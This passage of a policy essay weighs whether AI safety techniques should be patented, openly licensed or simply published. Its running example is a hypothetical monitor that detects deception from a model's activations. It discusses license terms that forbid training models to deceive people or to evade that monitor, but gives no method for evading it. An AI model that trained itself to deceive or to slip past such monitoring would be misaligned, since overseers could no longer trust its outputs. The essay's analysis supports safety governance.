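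A developer that runs the monitor only in other countries does not need a license, because the US patent has no force there. It could patent an improvement in the United States and sue American users without losing any rights it needs.

### Copyleft with an enforcer

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a more ambitious scheme, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), in "Leveraging IP for AI governance" (*Science*, 2023). Schmit and Wagner also describe it in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023). Under CAITE, developers would release models and training data free of charge, on condition that users follow ethical rules. Users might have to assess and disclose the risks of their applications, label deepfakes and report any bias they find.

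A quasi-governmental body would enforce the licenses on the developers' behalf. It could fine offenders, issue guidance, warn the public about harmful models or recall them, and reward whistleblowers. Schmit and Wagner compare it to a patent assertion entity, or "patent troll", but call it a "troll for good". They hope companies would join because holdouts would lose access to a growing stock of shared models and data. They leave open who would run the body and where it would sit. A wider community would decide the ethical rules.

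The enforcer solves a real problem, since few universities want to spend years suing AI companies. A patent owner can sue for damages or ask a court to stop the infringement, but it can't impose fines, and US courts usually refuse to enforce contract terms that exist only to punish. The enforcer would therefore need a statute before it could fine anyone, but the proposal's main attraction is that it would not have to wait for legislation.

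Vendrov and Kozak made a related proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for a "viral" license modeled on the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license. Anyone who used the licensed code or models would have to commit to safe practices, such as an audit by an AI safety organization, and require the same of anyone who built on their work. The license would combine broad principles with specific, enforceable clauses. It might also bind users to later versions, because many necessary safety measures don't exist yet, though they admit that this could put people off.

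They suggest several ways to enforce the license. A committee of respected people from AI safety and policy could decide whether someone had broken it, perhaps with the help of an automated test. Owners could sue, although a lawsuit would not deter a foreign government. After a serious violation, everyone else under the license might have to stop publishing work that builds on the licensed material.

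One commenter objected that large companies carefully avoid GPL software and write their own versions. The reply from Vendrov and Kozak's side was that the GPL threatens a company's whole proprietary product, while most safety clauses would be a small burden. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write the principles clearly enough for a lawyer to tell whether an employer was obeying them.

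A patent would partly answer the first objection, since a company that writes its own deception monitor avoids the copyright but not a patent on the method. Copyright may be even weaker for models, because model weights are largely not copyrightable, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. However, neither proposal centers on patents, and a patent doesn't force anyone to monitor for deception. A developer who finds the license conditions too demanding can look for another method or do without one. The more a license regulates users' behavior, the closer it comes to a behavioral-use license, which restricts use rather than keeping a method open.

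### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) limits this promise to parties that don't threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception is very broad. A competitor that wins customers from OpenAI harms it in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI could say that a researcher who publishes a way around its safeguards has harmed its users. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) criticizes the pledge for its many broad exceptions. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, a law professor, said it was unclear whether the pledge had any legal force and noted that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets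 and contracts.

The pledge also gave away little at the time, since OpenAI had only four US patents and two pending applications, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* (2024). Law360 compares the pledge with Tesla's 2014 promise not to assert its patents against companies that used its technology "in good faith". Tesla later listed the patents the promise covered, leaving out many of the thousands it owned. In 2023 it sued the energy storage company CAP-XX over two patents that were not on the list, after CAP-XX had sued a Tesla subsidiary. The suit was arguably defensive, but it shows how much an owner can exclude from a generous-sounding promise.

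### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft made firmer commitments by founding the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license certain AI patents to one another. Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group became board observers, according to SAIL's launch announcement (2026). The nine participants pay $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies, and no royalties. The license is worldwide and nonexclusive, and members can't transfer or sublicense it, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026).

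The license covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and their supporting software, including training software. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that it excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model.

The foundation says its members have filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families since 2019, but the license covers only a small part of these. A patent data firm estimated for Scherer that about 4% of IBM's portfolio would qualify, 3% of Microsoft's and under 2% of Meta's. About 41% of Anthropic's portfolio would qualify, but Anthropic has few patents. IBM and Microsoft own about 92% of the patents that qualify.

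OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when SAIL started. Its manager said it had not ruled out Chinese companies but was wary of any with a history of disregarding patents. SAIL was still looking for members in late May (Scherer, 2026, *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*), and it does not seem to have announced a much larger membership since. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told Scherer that membership could "snowball" as it has at the Open Invention Network, which has thousands of members. The comparison is imperfect because Linux is a shared product that all its users want to protect, while SAIL's members compete to build the best model.

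A university with a federal grant could probably join. Membership is open to any organization that accepts the agreement and is not on certain US government restricted lists, and the Bayh-Dole Act permits nonexclusive licenses. But the university would first have to check that it had not already promised a startup an exclusive license to any qualifying patent. It would also pay an annual fee for access to patents it has little need to license, since companies rarely sue universities over research.

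Many safety techniques probably fall within the license. A training procedure that makes a model more honest is clearly part of building a foundation model. The deception monitor reads a model's activations, so it is arguably supporting software. If adapted for hospitals, the monitor might count as an application or a field-specific version, and members would then need a separate license. The foundation would open the monitor only to its members, so a university that wants every developer to have it would do better to offer its own free license, whether or not it joins.

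### Seat belts and table saws

Volvo's seat belt is the favorite example of supporters of open patents. In 1959 the company introduced the three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent for free. US regulators began requiring shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars in 1968, when Bohlin's US patent still had more than ten years to run. Other carmakers didn't have to pay Volvo to comply.

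Volvo's seat belt patent is better evidence for openness than for patenting. Volvo helped by not enforcing the patent, but publishing the design without one might have worked just as well. Free access also did not ensure that people used the belts. In the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore a seat belt, and the share rose sharply after states began to require it.

SawStop, which took the opposite approach, makes table saws that detect the electrical change when skin touches the blade and stop the blade within about five milliseconds. In 2003 people associated with the company petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a safety rule, and the commission opened a formal proceeding in 2011 (Federal Register, 2023). In 2017 it proposed that a saw should cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe approaching the blade at one meter per second, and it revised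 the proposal in 2023.

The proposed rule specified a result and didn't name SawStop's technology. But in a statement published by the CPSC, a commissioner who voted against the 2023 version said it would in effect require patented technology. The company behind the petition had more than 100 related patents, and the commission didn't know which were still in force or on what terms anyone could license them. The commissioner warned that the rule could create a monopoly.

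SawStop had already shown that it would enforce its patents when it won a 2017 order that kept a competing Bosch saw out of the United States. In early 2024 it offered to give one important patent to the public once the rule took effect, but this did not satisfy its rivals. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that other SawStop patents could still block them, including some that seem to cover any device that reacts fast enough. It also points out that in May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, a manufacturer whose technology the commission had cited as an alternative.

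The commission withdrew the proposal and three others on September 29, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). To adopt such a rule later, it would have to propose a new one. The National Consumers League, which opposed the withdrawal, estimates that there are nearly 55,000 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

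The patents were not the only cause of this. The withdrawal notice doesn't mention them, and the commission was also dropping several unrelated rules. But the patents gave opponents a strong argument for years, and SawStop offered only one patent, more than 20 years after its petition.

### When a rule requires a patented method

An AI regulator could run into the same problem. If it required developers to catch 95% of the deceptions in a standard test, and only the university's monitor could do that, developers would have to use the patented method even though the rule didn't name it.

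The rule changes what the owner can charge. Suppose another monitor works almost as well but costs a developer $2 million a year more to run. Before the rule, the developer would pay no more than about $2 million a year for the university's monitor. The rule makes the alternative illegal, so if the developer's model earns $500 million a year, the owner could demand many times the old price, and the increase would come from the regulation rather than the invention.

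Technical standards create a similar difficulty. A standard-essential patent is one that a company can't avoid infringing if it follows the standard. CMS notes that the European bodies writing AI standards under the EU's AI Act have patent policies that could lead to such patents. Standards bodies commonly ask patent owners to promise licenses on fair and reasonable terms, but companies often go to court over what is fair.

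Congress could also provide for compulsory licenses. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a patent owner to license a patent on reasonable terms if others need it to meet certain pollution limits and have no reasonable alternative. No similar law covers AI safety. A developer could try the airline's argument from *IRIS v. Japan Airlines*, but that argument is weak if the safety rule requires only a result, not a particular method.

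An irrevocable free license avoids the dispute if the university grants it before the regulator writes the rule. SawStop's rivals had good reason to think that access to one patent was not enough, so the regulator should ask for a license to every patent a developer would need, including patents on improvements.

### Would publication do the same for less?

The main objection to open patenting is that a university can give everyone the monitor simply by publishing it. A patent usually costs tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for lawyers, and enforcing one can cost millions. An open license brings in no royalties to pay for either.

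Supporters reply that publication (often called defensive publication when it is meant to block later patents) may not stop a patent that it should stop. Schultz and Urban report that examiners spend only 8 to 18 hours on an application and may miss a relevant document. Patent lawyers also describe familiar things in strange words, such as "an elongated trough" for a children's slide. An earlier patent is easier for an examiner to find and compare with a new application because it was written for examiners.

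This is a modest advantage. Schultz and Urban were thinking largely of software projects with poorly explained code, whereas a safety paper normally describes its method in detail. A university could also file an application, let the patent office publish it and then abandon it, although the funding agency may choose to take over the application. The abandoned application would still count as prior art, and the university would save the remaining cost of obtaining a patent.

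The stronger reply is that publishing the monitor can't stop the company from patenting its way of moving the classifier between models, if that method is new and not obvious, while a share-alike patent license can oblige the company to share it. The license works only if the company needs the original monitor, the university is willing to sue, and courts would uphold the patent. The university must also be able to detect infringement, which is difficult when a developer runs the monitor on its own servers. A patent often takes two years or more to issue, so the university may gain bargaining power only after the first version of the monitor is out of date.

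For most safety techniques, publication is therefore probably the better choice. A patent makes more sense for a basic method that many developers are likely to build on for years, especially if a regulator may later require it. The team can delay the decision by filing a provisional application, posting its paper the next day, and using the time before the full application is due to find out whether companies are building on the monitor. Patent law allows twelve months for this, though the standard clause in federal grants shortens it to ten.

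## The case for patenting to restrict use

A free license to the deception monitor would also cover developers who used it to build more capable models or to train a model to lie undetected. The owner of such a technique could instead license it only to users who accept conditions on how they use it. In *Using Patents as a Gavel* (Stanford Law School, 2024), Bonginkosi Shozi calls this practice "ethical licensing" and describes the motive as power over other people's conduct.

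### Restricting a safety technique and slowing AI down

Some people instead want to delay AI by holding patents on the methods that make it more powerful. The two plans are easy to confuse because both rely on the right to refuse a license, but they need different patents and aim at different results.

An owner who puts conditions on a deception monitor still wants nearly every developer to run it, whereas an owner who wants to delay AI hopes that nobody uses the patented technique. Withholding a safety technique is a poor way to slow AI down. If the university refuses to license the monitor, AI companies can build the same models and release them without it, except in the unusual case where a developer can't sell its model without the technique. To cause delay, an owner needs a patent on something developers want for commercial reasons, such as a cheaper way to train a model. If the owner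 refuses to license that method, AI companies have to pay more or build weaker models.

### How an owner can restrict use

A field-of-use restriction allows some uses of an invention and forbids others. The Supreme Court upheld one in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). A manufacturer had a license to make amplifiers for home use but sold some to a company that used them in cinemas, and both companies knew about the limit. The Court held that the buyer infringed the patent. A patent owner can therefore sue someone who uses the invention outside the permitted field, even if that person never signed a contract with the owner.

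This power largely ends with an authorized sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Court held that a patent owner who sells a product can't use the patent to control what the buyer does with the product, and the same applies when a licensee makes a sale its license permits. If the university let a startup sell monitoring software without limits, and a customer then used the software to train deceptive models, the university could rely only on whatever contract the customer had signed.

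An owner can also set conditions for a license, such as regular reports or an outside audit. It can refuse to license at all, since the patent statute says that refusal is not patent misuse, though a court may still decline to order an infringer to stop. It can also end the license of a user who breaks the terms. Termination works best when the owner runs the technology on its own servers and can cut off access. Hosting the monitor this way would be difficult, because developers would have to send the university their models' activations, and few would agree.

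### Conditions for the deception monitor

In the invented example, the university could offer a license with these terms:

1. Any developer may use the monitor free of charge to look for deception in models it builds or runs.
2. No user may train a model to deceive people or to avoid detection by the monitor, except in research the university has approved.
3. No user may adapt the monitor to make a model more capable without the university's written consent.
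4. No user may advertise a model as monitored for deception unless it has tested the monitor on that model.
5. A user with annual revenue above $50 million must pay an independent auditor to check its records once a year. The auditor tells the university only whether the user has kept to the terms.
6. A user who sells the monitor must put the same limits in its customers' contracts.
7. A user who breaks a term has 30 days to stop. After that it loses the license for new models but may keep running the monitor on models it has already released.

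Item 3 would cause the most trouble. A model that deceives people less is also more useful, so the license would have to define "more capable" in terms an auditor could apply. For example, the university might require consent only when a developer uses the monitor's scores to choose training data, a use that leaves records.

The patent may not support item 3 either. If its claims cover a classifier that detects deception, a classifier that detects honest mistakes may not infringe them. The university could try for a broader claim that covers both, but an examiner would be more likely to reject it. The university could also rely on the developer's promise in the contract, but that binds only those who signed. US law is less favorable to license terms that extend beyond the patent's scope, as Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) note in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*.

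Item 5 has a revenue threshold because a $100,000 audit would be trivial for a frontier laboratory but could lead a small startup to do without the monitor. Item 7 lets a user keep the monitor on released models for a similar reason.

### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licenses

The best precedent for such terms comes from CRISPR, a cheap and flexible tool for changing the DNA of living cells. The Broad Institute, a research center run with MIT and Harvard, owns some of the basic patents. In September 2016 it announced a license that let the seed company Monsanto use CRISPR in agriculture but prohibited three uses. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gave the institute's reasons as its chief business officer:

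- **Gene drives**, which spread a new gene rapidly through a whole wild species. They might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they could also disrupt ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds**, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The ban does not cover plants that are naturally sterile.
- **Tobacco.** Researchers may still use the plant as a model organism, and companies may use it to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

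Broad had already restricted a medical license. Its 2014 agreement with the gene-editing company Editas Medicine bars work on human embryos and human germ cells (sperm and eggs), according to *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017). Editas also may not modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

The agricultural bans would have been weaker if seed companies could have licensed CRISPR from another source without them. DuPont Pioneer, another seed company, held exclusive agricultural rights to a rival set of CRISPR patents, including those of the University of California, Berkeley. Broad and DuPont Pioneer agreed to license the two sets jointly, and the joint license kept all three bans, as the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains. A company that needed either set for commercial crops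 therefore faced the same conditions.

There is little evidence that these bans changed what anyone did. No company had ever sold sterile seeds of this kind, although the idea was decades old, and a UN body had recommended a moratorium in 2000, so Monsanto probably gave up very little by accepting the ban on them. No licensee is publicly known to have dropped a project because of the bans, though a company that decided against one would have had no reason to announce it.

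The written limits also don't apply to universities and nonprofits doing internal research, because they need no written license for it (Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*). Some of the most advanced work on gene drives is nonprofit. Target Malaria, which hopes to use them against mosquitoes, has promised a royalty-free license for malaria control in developing countries (Target Malaria's *Intellectual property*).

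The Broad Institute's refusal to license the editing of human embryos for clinical use did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The Chinese authorities, rather than the institute, punished him.

An older case offers better evidence that such restrictions have an effect. Alan Roses, a geneticist at Duke University, identified a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease in 1993. Smart Genetics, which later held a sublicense, wanted to sell tests for it directly to consumers, but Roses would allow testing only for people with a physician's certification. After he and Duke told the company that it was breaking their terms, it eventually shut down, according to Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*. The company may have closed for other reasons. Duke also had advantages that a university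 with a deception monitor would lack, because it was dealing with a known licensee and anyone could see whether the company was selling tests to the public.

### Kevin Esvelt and gene drives

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, helped invent the CRISPR gene drive and wanted to use patents on it to make other scientists more open. In October 2016 he said that university laboratories should have to disclose their plans before starting any gene drive experiment and follow safety procedures that he and others had agreed on in 2015. He was a coauthor of a Harvard patent application on gene drives and was talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about also using the universities' basic CRISPR patents, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016).

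Esvelt had reason to worry about other laboratories. He worked out the idea in 2014, mostly on paper. Within months, a California team thought of it independently and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safeguards against the flies escaping. A patent could have given him some power even over that team.

Academic scientists can usually ignore patents because owners rarely sue them. Esvelt proposed to break with that custom. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that the plan was legally possible but that Esvelt might have to sue to enforce it.

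Neither Esvelt nor the universities appear to have sued anyone. In slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) described gene drive technology as entirely nonprofit and credited intellectual property with preventing for-profit use. The patents may have helped, though companies would also have struggled to make money from a gene that spreads through wild animals by itself. He also called for a registry where researchers would share proposals before starting experiments. The 2016 plan was meant to force that kind of openness, so it had probably not succeeded by then.

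### Stuart Newman's human-animal chimeras

Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on creatures he never meant to make, chimeras produced by mixing cells from human and animal embryos. He chose them after the activist Jeremy Rifkin challenged him in the mid-1990s to propose an invention that was feasible and possibly profitable but would shock most people. The application covered both the process and the creatures, and Newman's lawyer said they would use the patent to block anyone else who tried to commercialize the process, The Washington Post (1998) reported.

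The patent office rejected the application in June 1999, partly because the claims were broad enough to include a human being (BioCentury, *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit*, 1999). Newman kept pursuing the application until the final refusal in 2005. Kamenetsky's *Chimera conflict* reports that while the application was pending, Rifkin warned scientists discussing human-mouse embryos that they would be liable for infringement if the patent were granted.

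Newman never got the power to stop anyone. In PBS's *Extended Interview*, he said that he would have refused every license, but that he probably could not have restricted some scientific work. He also said that researchers were by then proposing work that scientists had dismissed as outrageous when he first applied.

The application succeeded as publicity, since Newman counted about 50 law review articles that discussed it. BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* reports that he wanted to keep others from profiting from such creatures. The refusal helped with that, because a company has less reason to invest in an invention it can't patent. But it did not forbid the research, since anyone can still make an unpatentable invention.

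### Behavioral-use licenses

AI developers have tried to restrict use mostly through the licenses on their models and code. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) argued that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, whereas owners can sue users who break a license. The paper turned several principles from the Montreal Declaration, a set of AI guidelines, into sample clauses. One requires users to tell people when the technology has affected a decision about them.

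They based other clauses on a model's known weaknesses. A weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States performed very badly elsewhere, so their sample clause forbids forecasts outside that region. For an object detector that works poorly in bad light, they suggested banning its use in law enforcement and surveillance. This approach suits safety techniques because a monitor that doesn't work can give people false confidence in a dangerous model. Item 4 of the license above applies the same idea.

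Contractor and colleagues advise owners to decide in advance how they would detect a violation, what harm it could do and how they would respond. They suggest annual audits or periodic reports when misuse is hard to detect. They also argue that large organizations will often police themselves, because their lawyers review the license of any software they adopt. Vague terms give these lawyers little guidance. For example, the license for JSON, a widely used data format, requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they comply.

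Several well-known models came with restrictions on how people may use them. The BigScience research collaboration released its language model BLOOM under a license with such restrictions in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed a month later with similar terms. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits military use, among other things. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model in December 2024 but released R1 a month later under a standard open-source license with no such limits. Developers who want to call their models open source have to give up these restrictions, because the usual definition of the term forbids limits on fields of use.

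Such terms are also easy to break once a model is public. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this violated its policy, but it could not take the model back. A patent would have helped only if it applied in China and Meta was willing to sue the researchers there.

### Holding patents to slow AI

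The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* proposes that altruistic inventors should patent dangerous technologies and go to court to keep everyone from using them. Its main AI example is FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central computation in large language models. If an activist had patented it and refused all licenses, the post argues, AI would have been less profitable and attracted fewer researchers. Nonprofits could also buy such patents from inventors willing to sell at a discount.

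Besides the limits on a patent's term and territory, the proposal concedes that secretive laboratories could probably use a patented method without getting caught. It also raises the concern that academics could rely on a legal exemption for research. In the United States that exemption is very narrow, so academics depend more on owners choosing not to sue them.

One commenter raised the more serious problem that a campaign of lawsuits could push AI laboratories to build defensive portfolios by patenting methods they now keep secret. Their rivals would then learn from the published applications. The proposer replied that this objection had changed their mind about using the strategy against AI risk. The commenter also thought the campaign would need hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the laboratories.

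Another commenter, who had obtained a patent, suggested a way to avoid contributing to dangerous research. The law doesn't require inventors to build what they patent, so activists could patent many untested ideas and sue whoever later made one work. However, Newman had not built his chimeras either, and the patent office complained, among other things, that his description was too vague. An activist who described a training method well enough to patent it would give useful instructions to every laboratory outside the country.

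Even a good patent would probably come too late, because developers would have years to find another method while the activist waited for the patent to be granted and then for a court to rule. A patent on a basic and unavoidable technique could delay developers significantly, but the activist would have to invent the technique before the leading laboratories did.

### Would restrictions make some models less safe?

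The most obvious danger of restricting a safety technique is that some developers will refuse the conditions and release their models without it. A developer might accept every limit on misuse but object to letting an auditor see its training records.

The owner can reduce this risk by restricting harmful uses and leaving ordinary monitoring free for everyone, as the license above does. An honest developer can comply with a ban on training models to deceive people at no cost. The audit is expensive, but the university could drop it if too many developers refused.

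The objection that conditions bind the wrong people is harder to answer. A criminal or a hostile government won't ask for a license, and can learn how the monitor works from the published patent. If they are the main worry, keeping the details secret makes more sense than patenting them. Restrictions are better suited to preventing capabilities spillover, because the companies most able to turn the monitor into a more powerful model are large, have lawyers and can afford to pay damages. But they would do this inside their own laboratories, where the university could not see it without an audit. The conditions that burden developers least are therefore also the least likely to prevent spillover.

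Guerrini and colleagues also point out that restrictions lower the price an owner can charge. This makes little difference if the monitor is free, but it could matter a lot to a licensing office with an exclusive offer from the AI company.

### What federal funding rules out

A university with a federal grant can't impose its conditions on the government, because the Bayh-Dole Act gives the government its own license. If the university banned military use, the Defense Department and its contractors could ignore the ban.

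Under the Act, grantees are also expected to bring their inventions into use, and failure to do so is a ground for march-in. This test applies separately to each field of use, so in theory an agency could order a license for a use that the university had excluded. This seems unlikely, since officials would have to explain why the public needed the excluded use. The Broad Institute's CRISPR work had NIH funding, and no agency appears to have treated the institute's bans on certain uses as a breach of the Act.

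A university that licenses the monitor widely and forbids a few uses is therefore probably safe. A university that patented a federally funded training method and refused every license in order to slow AI would be in a much weaker position, because it would defeat the Act's main purpose. That strategy is better suited to privately funded work.

### Who decides which uses are acceptable?

A university that restricts a technique makes a decision that normally belongs to a legislature. Scheinerman and Sherkow describe such private restrictions as largely undemocratic, because the public has no say in them, and warn that they could quickly be reversed. Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx (2021) make a similar complaint in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*. Other owners may choose different limits or none, and an owner's good intentions may weaken as the patent's commercial value grows.

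Meta has already changed its mind in this way. Days after the Reuters report in November 2024, it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, despite its general ban on military use. Meta did not need anyone's permission to make this exception, though many people would defend the decision.

Guerrini and colleagues, who include Sherkow, answer that private limits are useful because legislatures are slow. One owner can act without waiting for a consensus, the inventors often understand the dangers first, and the patent's expiry gives lawmakers a long but limited time to write permanent rules. They see licenses as a supplement to regulation and urge owners to publish their restrictions and the reasons for them, as Broad did. Broad's bans were fairly uncontroversial, since one followed a UN recommendation and another followed strong medical evidence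 about smoking.

The university would have less agreement to rely on, because scientists and governments broadly oppose sterile seeds and smoking but disagree about how fast AI capabilities should advance. It could fairly easily defend a ban on training models to deceive the public, but a ban on making models more capable would impose one side's answer to an open political question.

Several proposals would give the public more influence. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar, wants a government advisory committee to decide when to control gene-editing patents, and Feeney and colleagues prefer an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization. Either committee would act more slowly than a private owner, and governments would have to create it first. Scheinerman and Sherkow suggest that licensors could consult panels of randomly chosen citizens, which the university could do on its own.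 The panel might need several months to learn about the monitor and agree on conditions, but it could do so while the university waited for its patent to issue.

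## The case for publishing without a patent

A safety technique does the most good when every developer can use it immediately, and the simplest way to allow that is to publish it without a patent. A developer could read the paper on the deception monitor and have engineers testing it the next day. A free patent license permits the same uses, but a cautious company will still ask its lawyers to read the terms, and the university still has to pay for the patent. Calvin and Leung report that some researchers also object on principle, because they see broad theoretical methods in AI as mathematical truths rather than human inventions.

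### How a paper blocks later patents

A patent office should grant a patent only on something new and not obvious. Once the team posts its paper, the monitor is no longer new, so nobody who applies later should get a patent on it, in the United States or abroad. Examiners also consider the paper when they judge whether a later idea is obvious, so it blocks patents on minor variations too.

Some countries let a team apply for a patent after publishing its own work. Japan and South Korea have a one-year grace period like the one in US law, though the inventors have to claim it. Europe makes exceptions only for official exhibitions and for disclosures that abuse the inventor's rights, such as a breach of confidence, and China's exceptions are nearly as narrow. A team that posts its paper before filing can therefore still apply within a year in the United States, but not in Europe and usually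 not in China.

For that year, other developers can't be sure the method will stay free to use. The university can reassure them by stating in the paper that it won't seek a patent, which would help a developer defend itself if the university later sued. It can also release the code under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent license.

A paper does not block a patent application filed before the paper appeared. If the AI company in the example applied to patent its own version of the monitor on May 1, 2027, and the team posted its paper on June 1, the team might not find out until the application became public in November 2028. This is a reason to publish quickly and to be careful about showing unpublished results to a company that might file first.

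### What the paper has to contain

To work as a defensive publication, a paper needs a reliable date and must be available where an interested expert could find it with reasonable effort, such as on a public preprint server rather than in an internal report. It must also explain the method well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out.

The hardest requirement is completeness. A single document defeats a patent claim for lack of novelty only if it describes everything in the claim. Suppose the company tries to patent a system that does four things:

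1. It records a model's activations.
2. It scores them with a classifier.
3. It flags answers that score above a threshold.
4. It fits a mathematical map between the activations of an old model and a new one, so that the old classifier works on the new model without retraining.

An ordinary academic paper on the monitor would cover only the first three items, so the company could argue that the fourth made its system new. If the team added a paragraph on how to fit such a map, for example by running the same 1,000 prompts through both models, the company could no longer claim that basic version. The team wouldn't need to have tested the idea, as long as a skilled reader could follow the description.

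A good defensive publication therefore includes variations that an academic paper would leave out. The team could mention other layers, other kinds of classifier and other responses to a flag, such as blocking the answer or alerting a person. This might take an afternoon. Ordinary technical words also help an examiner find the paper. In case an examiner misses it, anyone can send it to the US patent office during a limited period after the rival application becomes public, and a first submission of up to three documents is free.

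Developers also need the team's code and data, and some idea of how long the method is likely to work. Guest and colleagues worry that alignment research can create a false sense of security, and they want researchers to routinely say whether a technique will still help as AI systems become more capable.

### Three techniques that spread through publication

Training from human feedback began as a safety technique, and developers now use it for most chatbots. In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system without writing down its goal. A person compares pairs of short clips of the system's behavior, a neural network learns to predict which clip the person will prefer, and the system learns to behave in ways the network predicts the person will prefer. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback.

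OpenAI published reinforcement learning from human feedback without patenting it, according to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026). By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all trained chatbots with the method. The five-year wait probably had little to do with legal rights, since language models first had to become good enough to benefit. Anyone can now learn every stage of the method from Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

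Rivals took up constitutional training faster. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) described a model that criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the results. Google researchers published related experiments with AI feedback within nine months. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes this as constitutional AI with chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

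Anthropic does not appear to have sought a patent on constitutional training. PatentVest found that the company owned about 17 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) but had filed only about one of them itself, on an agent that operates software. PARAT, a database of companies' AI activity, shows no AI patents filed by Anthropic through 2024, probably because the agent patent became public only when the patent office granted it in August 2025.

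The sparse autoencoder may be the interpretability method that spread fastest. It separates a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which match recognizable ideas, such as a particular city or a mistake in code. An independent team published a version for language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published one in October. By August 2024, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a large free collection of trained autoencoders for its Gemma models. Anthropic doesn't seem to have patented this method either.

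Publication was enough for leading companies to adopt one another's methods. These cases can't show how much a patent would have slowed adoption, since no patent on the original methods seems to have hindered it.

### What the patent records show

PatentVest found no alignment method in any of OpenAI's 69 patent families and concludes that the company patents its products but not its alignment methods. However, IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC*, a listing of the company's patents and trademarks, includes a filing under 2025 titled "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies". OpenAI therefore seems to have filed for a patent on a safety method that it had also published.

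PatentVest could easily have missed this filing, since it warns that almost everything OpenAI had filed since early 2025 was not yet public. If OpenAI filed in 2025, it either relied on the US grace period or had filed a provisional application before announcing the method. The listing does not give the claims, so it is unclear how much of the method OpenAI wants to control.

PatentVest's conclusion also depends on a narrow definition of alignment. Its list includes an application on a classifier that detects hateful, violent and sexual material. Another application covers an agent that operates a computer, with a safety layer that reads the agent's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. OpenAI may think of this layer as part of a product, but it is also a monitor. Despite the application on the classifier, OpenAI published a paper and test data and let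 its customers use the tool free on material its models generated, according to its *New and improved content moderation tooling*.

DeepMind files patent applications on training methods more openly. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists applications on training networks with preference feedback and on averaging several models trained with rewards. A third covers blending the outputs of two language models, with a "realignment parameter" that affects how the system combines them. DeepMind researchers had also published papers on the averaging and blending methods in 2024. DeepMind can't enforce these applications unless a patent office grants them.

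OpenAI is also filing many more patents than before. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* counts 4 filings in 2022 and 56 in 2025, including patents from companies it bought, and the 2025 figure will probably rise as more applications become public. PARAT counts only 28 AI patents filed by OpenAI from 2015 to 2025, so the totals depend heavily on the counting method. But the change was already visible in August 2024, when The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* reported that the company was trying to get patents granted unusually quickly.

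The field's custom of publishing has therefore survived, but publishing no longer means that a company has given up its patent rights. A developer that adopts a method from a company's paper may later find that the company has patented it. A publicly funded team that wants to keep its method free to use should say so explicitly.

### What a federal grantee still has to do

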